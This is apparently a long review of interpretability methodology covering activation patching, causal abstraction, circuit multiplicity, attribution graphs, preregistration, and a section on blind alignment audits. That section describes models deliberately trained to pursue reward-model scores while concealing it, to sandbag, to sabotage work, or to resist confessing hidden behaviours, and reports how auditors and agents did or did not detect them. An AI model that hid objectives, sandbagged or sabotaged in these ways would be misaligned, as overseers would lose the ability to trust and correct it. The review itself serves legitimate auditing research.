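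This calculation wrongly leaves the shortened vector at its reduced length of 0.447, whereas the formula for patching requires length one. At length one, the vector is (0, 0.894, 0.447), and patching along it moves the output to 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic gives no loss. But the diagonal direction's readable part is the same once rescaled, so that direction now passes the test too. In the three-neuron version, the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one, with or without rescaling. It can in the two-neuron version, where the real signal lies outside the layer.

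So the verdict depends on where a researcher draws the boundary of a component. Makelov and colleagues concede this, but defend their boundary by pointing out that attention heads and MLP layers tend to do different jobs, so an explanation that mixes their activations is likely to be more complex.

Wu and colleagues' second argument is that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Their own searches often change far more, around 85% in one study of another model. When they repeated this experiment, they got 4% in the MLP layer and about 70% in the residual stream. They also point out that the preference measure can mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half, but the network behaves as before.

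That objection is correct in principle but weaker for these prompts, where the network starts with a strong preference for the right name. On a typical prompt, removing 46.7% of that preference reduces the odds for the right name from about 33:1 to 6.5:1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components share the position signal, so three components with an effect this size would change the answer. For the facts, Wu and colleagues have the stronger case. The search and the test used the same single pair of facts, so the direction only had to represent "give this answer".

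The two sides partly agree, and Geiger later became an author of the conference version of the paper he had criticised. Both expect such directions to be common in MLP layers that lie between two communicating components, and Wu and colleagues regard them as simple facts about the geometry of representations. But if almost any MLP layer between such components contains a direction that changes the answer, finding one is poor evidence that the layer takes part in the computation.

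Patching the whole layer is a useful check, but it isn't conclusive on its own. In the two-neuron example, patching the other diagonal, (0.707, −0.707), moves the output to −3. Someone could argue that the layer contains two position signals that normally cancel out, and patching the whole layer wouldn't rule that out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because every MLP layer on the route would need such a pair. The result with random weights supports their view, since training can't have produced two balanced signals there.

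### When the map does the work

The direction search is a special case of a broader method called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate variables, such as "the unrepeated name came first". She then looks for a reversible map that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assigns some coordinates to each variable. To test this assignment, she exchanges a variable's coordinates between two inputs, maps the result back into an activation and runs the rest of the network. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of exchanges after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

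Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without the restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
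- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task, so its answers agree with the algorithm's.

These are fairly mild. The second holds almost surely for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

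Roughly, the result holds because a flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself, even if the network computes none of the algorithm's variables. By the second assumption, each activation identifies its input, so the map can assign it the values those variables should have for that input. After an exchange, the coordinates may not match any real input, but by the third assumption there is still an activation that makes the network give the required answer, and the map can turn the coordinates into that activation.

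The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They trained a small network to determine whether "the first two items match" and "the last two items match" are both true or both false. With linear maps, the fit to two proposed algorithms dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the algorithms' variables had become hard to find there. With nonlinear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. On an untrained network, the most flexible map still scored above 80%. One algorithm, which only copies the first item, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the map still being too small.

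They then tried the task with two names on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. An eight-layer nonlinear map reached 100% on untrained models of every size, though an untrained model can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the map scored nearly 100% on it throughout training. The theorem doesn't cover models that can't yet do the task, because its fifth assumption is that the network already solves it.

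The maps worked on new prompts that used names from training, but the score was low when all the test names were new. This suggests that the maps had learned facts about particular names. Testing on new names catches this failure, but it did not catch the problem with the MLP direction of Makelov and colleagues, which passed that test. A comparison with a random network would have raised suspicion in both cases.

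The theorem doesn't apply when the map is restricted to linear functions, and in the largest Pythia model the linear scores roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task. And the misleading diagonal came from a linear search. Researchers can use a linear map if they have good reasons, independent of its score, to expect linear features.

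### How many explanations fit one small network

A network with only a few neurons allows a more direct test, because a computer can check every candidate explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Using two common strategies, they then counted the explanations that perfectly met the field's standards.

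In the first strategy, the researcher finds a circuit and then interprets it. When every possible circuit was run with the rest of the network removed, 85 still computed XOR without error. Each of these can be interpreted by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that is consistent with its activations. There were 535.8 such assignments per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

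In the second strategy, the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. A search using only two formulas for XOR found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed every exchange test. Because both formulas and many placements passed, the tests identified neither the algorithm nor its location.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. The first strategy's counts are too low because the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one under the second.

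Not all of these explanations are serious rivals. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. Two of them differ only in whether one neuron computes "P or Q" or just "P", where P means "the inputs are not both 1" and Q means "neither input is 1". P is true whenever Q is true, so the two labels agree on every input. The output also doesn't depend on that neuron in either interpretation.

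Other pairs of interpretations differ more. In one, a neuron in the first hidden layer computes "not both", and in another, the same neuron computes "neither". The neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when one is, and highest when neither is, so a researcher who has to label each activation on or off can put the threshold in two places. The description "how many inputs are 0" would fit both interpretations, but it isn't a logic gate, so the search couldn't return it. The number of interpretations is therefore partly a result of allowing only logic gates as explanations. That restriction doesn't account for the 85 circuits, because they passed their test before anyone assigned gates to them.

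XOR also has only four input combinations, so many different explanations can fit it. When the researchers trained a network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates, up to four, and showed no clear change after that. A network that has to do more with the same neurons seems to allow fewer alternative explanations. But a larger network and richer data don't obviously solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

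Choosing the smallest circuit didn't leave only one candidate either. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring more than a match, such as a causal reason for every component the explanation leaves out. They also consider whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who claims to have found *the* mechanism has to rule out the others, but someone who only wants to predict or control the output can use any explanation that lets them do so. Méloux and colleagues read Wu and colleagues as defending direction search partly on these grounds.

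### Graphs with names added afterwards

Researchers who study large language models can't list every explanation. Many of them use an attribution graph, which covers a single prompt and has latents or neurons as its nodes. Even after a program removes the less influential nodes, dozens or hundreds can remain, so a researcher sorts them into groups, called supernodes, and names each group, which can take one to two hours per graph. Researchers often work backwards from the output, so they already know it when they choose the names.

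Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave this job to a language model. They made attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. GPT-5 mini labelled each latent using five texts that activated it, along with the tokens it most promoted or suppressed. To group the labels, GPT-5 mini proposed groups from the 50 most influential latents, assigned the rest, and then merged or dropped groups.

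Automating the step doesn't remove the hindsight. At every stage of the grouping, GPT-5 mini's input also included the prompt and the three next tokens to which Gemma assigned the highest probability. It was supposed to choose how finely to divide the latents based on the prompt. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", latents for neighbouring Southern states might form one group while Texas kept its own. This is a sensible way to make the graph readable, but giving Texas its own group relies on already knowing how the question should be solved.

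Patel and colleagues compared their automatic groups of latents with human groups. A language model read a description of a group and picked which of ten latents belonged to it. It was right 83.1% of the time for automatic groups drawn from the 100 most influential latents, 66.6% for human groups and 22.1% for random groups. So the automatic groups had themes that another model could recognise. The test can't show whether Gemma uses the members of a group together, or whether GPT-5 mini would have formed the same groups without seeing the answer.

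They also intervened on the network for questions like the one about Dallas. The annotator found a group for the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 prompts. Two of the other graphs contained suitable latents that it had missed, and one contained none. Suppressing the groups it found made the right answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely, even on prompts that Gemma had originally got wrong. These interventions are much better evidence than the names alone. A more specific test would replace the Texas group with one for California and see whether the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. General damage to the network could make Austin less likely, but it would be very unlikely to produce Sacramento.

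Patel and colleagues treat circuit tracing "as a tool for hypothesis generation", and their last experiment shows why that description fits. They annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was, read the top ten themselves and presented two. In one, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contained groups about rivers, although the text hadn't mentioned water. When Gemma kept writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the river groups reflect planning ahead.

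A graph picked from 1,000 for being interesting is weak evidence of planning, and this one also has a simpler explanation. "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so latents about rivers could help Gemma choose "Fork" even if it had prepared nothing beyond that word. To test this, a researcher could suppress the river groups at the word "North", force the next word to be "Fork" anyway, and let Gemma continue. If a river's name then becomes less likely than without the suppression, the groups were doing more than helping to choose "Fork". If it stays just as likely, this graph is no reason to think Gemma had a plan.

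## Blind audits and predictions made before the outcome is known

Investigators can't fit an interpretation to an answer they don't know. Blinding therefore has the investigator commit to an answer before learning the right one, and someone who knows the right one compares the two. In the mushroom example, the colleague who saw "poisonous" and then picked the latent labelled "decay" would have had to choose that latent before running the photograph.

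Nobody knows the right answer to most questions about a network. Researchers get around this difficulty by training a behaviour into a model and giving the model to investigators who haven't been told what the behaviour is, or by running an experiment and hiding the result from whoever has to predict it. Interpretability tools have sometimes helped in the first kind of test, but they didn't help at all in the largest test of the second kind.

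### Keeping the answer hidden

A blind investigator who can make many guesses may still hit the answer by luck. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tells a language model acting as auditor that the model it is examining may have exactly one hidden behaviour. The auditor must commit to the most likely candidate or say that there is no hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) allows ten predictions and counts a success if any of them is right. The extra guesses raise the chance of a lucky hit, as the forty labels did in the mushroom example. This matters less when the aim is to compare two tools under the same rule.

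The auditor's tools can also leak the answer. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked for flaws that researchers had planted in clinical prediction models. It could only send code that queried a model. The query tool added the flaw, so an error message that listed the tool's code might have revealed it. The researchers cut those lines from the messages and checked, for all 32 models, that flawed and clean versions replied in the same form. They also logged every call and read the ones in which GPT-6 Astra tried to look inside the tool.

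### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known blind audit of a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a human judge. A chatbot can exploit flaws in these scores. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models as an end in itself, and to conceal this.

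Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) describe SAEs as one of several techniques in the game and write that teams identified the objective by inspecting active latents.

An objective this specific is very hard to guess, so three correct answers are good evidence that the teams found real traces of it. With three successes in four attempts, though, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19% to 99%, so the result is poor evidence of how often such audits succeed. It also doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed, since the teams had other techniques as well.

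Marks and colleagues followed the game with an unblinded study of individual techniques. In one technique they introduced, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out things it has learned to hide as an assistant. An unblinded study can show that a technique can reveal the objective and can compare techniques one at a time, but it can't show that somebody without the answer would have tried the right prompt or recognised the right latent. For example, a researcher who knows that the objective concerns reward models can search the dictionary for that phrase, which is post-hoc selection.

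In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) distinguish their blind results from what they found afterwards. Their blind team could not reliably tell models that deliberately underperformed from harmless ones. Several techniques looked promising when the researchers tried them after the game, but they warn that this is not strong evidence that the team could have won. They also decline to estimate a detection rate from one team and ten models. Unlike the game of Marks and colleagues, theirs included harmless models built to cause false alarms, so an auditor who reported a problem in every model would be wrong about some of them.

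A later auditing game with decoys had better results, but it was easier because the models weren't trained to hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless ones. One researcher, working with an automated auditing agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. Coin flips would do this once in 32 games on average. The agent alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because its summary and average scores obscured the incriminating conversations among thousands of others. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations the agent had scored as most concerning.

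### Playing the game again

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but language-model agents can start each run without that knowledge. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the game of Marks and colleagues in 13% of runs. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%.

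Single agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Blinding doesn't prevent this, because an investigator who doesn't know the answer can still interpret later evidence to fit a first guess. Running a test that could disprove the guess helps. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools and hypothesized that the model recommends bottled water too often. It then asked the model for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model recommended packing bottled water.

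Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning the auditing game. But the researchers had also developed the agent on this game, so its results may not carry over to other games. In later replays, an agent whose training data include the published paper is no longer blind.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools on many more targets. They trained copies of a language model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

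With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format, and didn't examine the network's internals. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

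SAEs gave little benefit overall but helped a lot in some cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without SAE latents and in 8 of 16 with them. Two tools based on prompting reached 15 of 16. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE produced latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Anyone who knew the answer would have seen the connection, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

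### How the behaviour got there

Success also depends on how researchers train the behaviour into the model. Szablewski and colleagues gave small models one of three harmless behaviours, such as favouring Italian food, and matched how often each behaviour appeared across training methods. They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another network's activations. A blinded language model read the oracle's answers and proposed a behaviour, and a separate judge, given the correct behaviour, graded the proposal. To measure how lenient the judges were, the researchers also had them grade results from models with a different behaviour, and for the oracles these scores were very low.

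The blinded investigator was right 41.1% of the time for models trained directly on the behaviour, 16.3% for models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers, and 10.8% for models that had learned it from part of their ordinary training data, where researchers had inserted it. The last method is probably closer to how unwanted behaviours arise. A single success on an implanted behaviour may therefore depend as much on the training as on the tool. One example is the 21% accuracy that *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports for recovering a secret word, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

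*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a related problem in an audit of implanted clinical biases. Agents without interpretability tools recovered a bias more often when it appeared openly in the model's written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79), which makes some audits easy.

### What renaming two parameters does

When nobody planted the behaviour, tools have to be tested against a different kind of right answer. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses the measured effect of changing the prompt. Its system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary responses and has an agent run experiments to find the cause.

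In the main example, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second. For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the parameters to a and b.

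The agent also tried other edits:

| Edit | Responses with the wrong range |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Rename the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
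| Rename them "a" and "b" | 3% |

The second row rules out the rest of the script as the cause. The rows for single names show that the error requires both "max" and "min", though the first experiment alone might suggest that "max" misleads Gemma. When only "min" is renamed, the error nearly disappears even though "max" is still there.

### From experiments to claims

CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question for recognising it in a response. The question then stays fixed, so the agent can't redefine the behaviour after seeing the effect of an edit. For the evaluation data, the agent usually runs 10 to 15 experiments per behaviour.

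Karvonen and colleagues convert up to four of these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard claims that fall in between. Renaming both parameters changed the frequency by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counts as true.

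The thresholds are set apart because 30 responses give a noisy measurement. Suppose an edit really lowers a behaviour from 65% to 35%, exactly at the 30-point line. The measured change would be at most 15 points about 11% of the time and at least 50 points about 7% of the time. In the other 82% of cases, the claim would be left out.

The false claims aren't obviously false, since the investigating agent judged each edit promising enough to try. A language model wrote the descriptions of the edits without seeing the results, which keeps hints out of the wording. The baseline is somewhat circular, because the same 30 responses are used to flag a behaviour and to measure how common it is. A behaviour that was unusually frequent in those responses by chance is more likely to be flagged, and would then seem to decline after any edit. That effect is small compared with a 50-point threshold, and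 the researchers also reran the edits and dropped the roughly 10% of claims that didn't reproduce.

### Three tools and no improvement

The test is whether an interpretability tool helps a predictor judge these claims. The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and the claim and gives a probability that the claim is true. In the baseline condition it gets nothing else. In the other conditions it can make up to five calls to one of three tools:

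- An activation oracle answers questions about the activations in a chosen part of the conversation.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes the activation at each of up to 32 positions.
- An SAE lists the 15 strongest latents, with their labels, at each of up to 32 positions.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the second tool, in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a description is good if the rebuilt activation is accurate. As with an SAE, that criterion doesn't reward identifying what caused an output.

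The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is again the AUROC, this time for rating true claims above false ones.

| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE latents | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

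No tool improved on using the conversation alone, and two made Gemini perform clearly worse. The researchers tested this unusually thoroughly for a negative result. They found no gain on a second model, Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, or when they varied the number of tool calls and positions. Having Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight didn't help either.

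### Why the tools did not help

Each claim is that one thing, such as a parameter's name, drives another, such as a wrong answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools usually described both things but almost never the connection between them. They had a language model check the autoencoder's output for 479 claims whose edits did change the behaviour. In three cases (0.6%), it found an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. Checking every position in the conversation, not just those the predictor chose, raised this only to 1.2%.

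That can't be the whole explanation, because the conversation seldom states the cause either, yet the predictor does fairly well with it. The result on weaker hints is more informative. The autoencoder's output contained at least one supporting hint for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so it did carry information. But adding these hints to the baseline prediction changed the AUROC by only 0.001, apparently because the predictor had already got the same information from the text.

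The tools also changed answers in a consistent direction. More than four fifths of the reversals caused by the autoencoder were towards "no effect". The predictor's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, so overall accuracy fell by about two points.

In one of these losses, a plausible reading misled even a blind predictor. A user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as a default value in the description of an unrelated tool. It is also the name of a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about listing famous streamers. The predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behaviour. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had identified where the name occurred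 and leaned towards the correct prediction.

The tool did better with a piece of code that Gemma wrongly explained as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The predictor first attributed this explanation to the surrounding text. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned optimisation throughout and never the surrounding text, so the predictor then correctly predicted that Gemma would explain the code the same way without that text.

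Activations from a single run may be the wrong evidence for this question, since Guo and colleagues proved that recordings alone can't determine how large an effect is. A predictor can narrow down the size using general knowledge about language models, but that information doesn't come from the recording. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it.

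Training on the experiments worked better than the tools. Models trained to predict how edits would change their own behaviour came close to Opus 4.8 on new claims. A different model trained on the same data did just as well, so there is no sign that the original models drew on their own internals. Explanations from models trained to describe their own behaviour helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

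### Implanted and natural behaviours

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools succeed on implanted behaviours because narrow training makes concepts active where they don't belong. If a model has a secret word, the word is active inside it even when nothing in the prompt mentions it, so an investigator can look for concepts unrelated to the prompt. When Gemma misreads randomNum, the active concepts, such as the names, the range and the arithmetic, are all in the prompt, so the investigator has to work out which of them contributed to the misreading.

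This is plausible, and it fits the low scores that Szablewski and colleagues got when they used less conspicuous training to implant a behaviour. But the two kinds of test differ in their task as well as in the origin of the behaviour. An auditor has to think of the hidden behaviour among countless possibilities, where even a vague hint can help, while CHIVE's predictor only has to judge a specific hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues also overstate the contrast when they cite AuditBench for clear gains from such tools, since SAEs hardly helped there. To separate the two explanations, somebody could write CHIVE's kind of claim about a model with an implanted behaviour. If the tools still didn't help, the form of the question would be the likelier reason.

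They also doubt that the tools are much needed to come up with hypotheses. They took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with the autoencoder, described each to older Claude models, and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes and could have unintentionally hinted at them.

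CHIVE's predictors are allowed to read the network but not to intervene on it. This rule is necessary because a predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment itself, and one that could patch activations would come close to doing so. But the rule excludes the methods that give the best evidence about causes, so the result is not evidence against patching or steering. The rule also leaves the best achievable score unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

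The choice of claims also limits the result. For Gemma, the experiments produced 4,433 claims. The researchers balanced true and false claims and removed those with vague causes, several changes at once or effects that didn't reproduce, which left 1,294. This filtering could favour the baseline by keeping the causes that are easiest to spot in the text, but that is less of a worry because the tools gave no gain on the full set either. Even the full set, though, contains only behaviours that appear in at least 30% of responses and that researchers could investigate by editing the prompt. Researchers most want interpretability tools for cases where no such edit exists, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without saying so. No group outside the original team seems to have repeated the CHIVE comparison yet, though the code and data are public.

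## Preregistration in interpretability research

CHIVE's predictors couldn't fit their answers to the results because someone else withheld them. A researcher working alone can get some of the same protection from preregistration, which means writing down what she expects, how she will measure it and what would prove her wrong, and dating the document before she sees the results. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that clinical trials have long required preregistration and that psychology has increasingly adopted it. AI conferences and journals don't require it, according to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, and the NeurIPS workshops on it in 2020 and 2021 attracted few papers.

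### Prediction and postdiction

The usual argument for preregistration comes from Nosek and colleagues (2018), whom Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams summarise. A researcher makes a prediction when she states a hypothesis before seeing the data that test it, and a postdiction when she forms or revises a hypothesis to explain data she has already seen. A postdiction can be true, but its fit to those data is much weaker evidence for it. In the earlier example with forty labels, a fit found after seeing the output favoured the explanation by only about 1.1 to 1, while a successful prediction favoured it by 18 to 1. Readers need to know whether the researcher made a prediction or a postdiction, but they usually can't tell from the finished paper.

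Philosophers have long argued about whether a successful prediction counts for more than an equally good fit to known facts. Choi argues in *Preregistration and Predictivism* that everyone who thinks it does has reason to support preregistration, though their reasons differ slightly. The Center for Open Science, which runs a large registry, gives the more practical reason that researchers can easily, without meaning to, test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it.

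### A registration for one latent

An interpretability registration has to fix more than a hypothesis, because almost every step offers a choice. Take the earlier latent whose top twenty texts were all contract clauses containing "shall". Three labels fitted those texts equally well: "legal prose", "the word *shall*" and "obligation". Suppose a researcher favours "obligation", meaning that the text tells somebody to do something, in whatever words. Her registration might look like this:

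| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model and layer | Gemma-2-2B, output of layer 12, with a checksum of the weights |
| Dictionary | One named SAE with 16,384 latents, also with a checksum |
| Rule for choosing the latent | Highest correlation with obligation in 1,000 exploratory texts; this picked latent 2,817 |
| Earlier exploration | Read the top texts of 60 latents and tried three labels for this one |
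| Label | "Tells somebody to do something, in any words and any kind of text" |
| New data | 100 passages of each kind: (1) contract clauses that impose a duty with "shall"; (2) contract clauses that impose no duty and lack "shall"; (3) recipes and house rules that impose a duty in other words; (4) sentences such as "Shall we dance?"; (5) other text |
| Exclusions | Passages on which two raters, who can't see the activations, disagree; passages from documents used in exploration |
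| Metric | Balanced accuracy; the latent counts as active above 10% of its exploratory maximum |
| Null model | The same selection and test on 20 SAEs, each trained on a copy of the network with random weights |
| Supports the label | Score of at least 0.85, active on at least 70% of group 3, and a higher score than all 20 null models |
| Refutes the label | Score below 0.70, or active on less than half of group 3 |
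| Anything else | Inconclusive |

Groups 2 to 4 are included to distinguish the three labels. If the latent responded to the word "shall", it would be active on groups 1 and 4, and the label "obligation" would score ½ × (0.5 + 0.67) = 0.58. If it responded to legal prose, it would be active on groups 1 and 2, and "obligation" would get the same score. A simpler test that compared only group 1 with group 5 would give all three labels a score of 1, so it couldn't distinguish them even if it were preregistered.

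Some other entries prevent choices that look harmless. If she hadn't fixed the 10% threshold, she could later try 0% or 50% and keep whichever gave the best score. The null models have to go through the same selection because the real latent was chosen as the best of 16,384. The registered claim is only about when the latent is active. A claim that the network uses the latent to represent obligations would need its own entry, with an intervention and a predicted change in the output.

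Vaccaro argues that a preregistration should include the exploration that came before it. A researcher who tried fifteen versions of a prompt before registering one may have done nothing wrong, but she may have picked that version because it gave the expected result. Vaccaro also wants the document to include the verbatim prompts and exact model versions, since small changes in either can alter the outcome.

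### One circuit search with thousands of settings

A registration usually fixes a single path through the analysis, but Mahale, whose study came up earlier as an example of undisclosed flexibility, registered a grid of paths. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same account if they applied the same tool to the same network with different defensible settings. The study used GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the milk to" with "Mary".

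The grid varied seven choices, including the metric that scores a circuit, the values that replace the removed components, and the random seed. Every option had to come from a published implementation, so Mahale couldn't inflate the disagreement with settings that nobody would use. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a standard statement of properties such as its size and the band of layers it occupies. If a person or a language model had written the statements, the wording could have made two circuits sound more alike or more different than they were.

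Mahale planned 18,480 analyses. One of the tool's seven search objectives didn't run on the tool's standard task, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a statement. Mahale discarded the others by a rule fixed in advance and didn't repair any failures. But analyses failed more often with some metrics than with others, so the usable ones no longer cover the planned grid evenly.

If pᵢ is the share of analyses that give statement i, the chance that two analyses drawn at random disagree is

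F = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

F was 73.2%, and the most common statement accounted for 41.1% of the analyses. F had to be at least 63% because no statement had a larger share than that. Mahale proposes that an analyst may file a statement at tolerance α only if at least 1 − α of the defensible analyses support it. The most common statement would qualify only if a regulator accepted a tolerance of 59%.

Agreeing on a standard metric, the most influential of the seven choices, would only reduce the disagreement to 59.4%. Circuit size matters much more. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. That was above the registered threshold, but it means most of the headline figure reflects disagreement about size, or differences that come with size.

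At fixed size, statements from discovered circuits disagreed less often than statements from random circuits, by 0.27 to 0.42. These averages hide a reversal, which the results at some of the ten sizes show:

| Connections in the circuit | Pairs that disagree, discovered circuits | Pairs that disagree, random circuits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 34% | 66% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
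| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Discovered circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always gave the same statement, but so did random circuits of those sizes, probably because large random circuits spread evenly over the network's layers. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism, and a statement can pass Mahale's test of stability just because it is too vague to vary. These two sizes account for 2,692 of the 7,561 usable analyses, so they lower the average disagreement considerably.

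Mahale also registered the prediction that the statements would disagree by at least 10 percentage points more than the circuits' actual behaviour did. The prediction succeeded, with a pooled gap of 33 points. But among circuits of the same size, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes and negative at five of those six. Mahale reports the pooled result because it was the registered one and adds the breakdown by size because the pooled result alone would mislead, which seems right. Registration stopped Mahale from swapping the prediction for a better one, but somebody still had to notice that it combined circuits of very different sizes.

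This is a single-author preprint on one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M, including criteria for a failed replication, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. No results seem to have been published since.

### Different circuits, same behaviour?

The typical pair of circuits in Mahale's study shared only 4% of the connections that appeared in either one. This would be less worrying if the circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found on another task.

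In one study, researchers gave five Pythia models a copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should continue with D. The researchers drew tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and searched for a circuit three times on each, which gave 75 circuits across the five models. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped on common ones. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands didn't disturb the answers either. A researcher who had only compared the circuits' connections could easily have announced a special mechanism for rare words.

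The null result is more convincing because the researchers checked that their method could find a difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. Their method then found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

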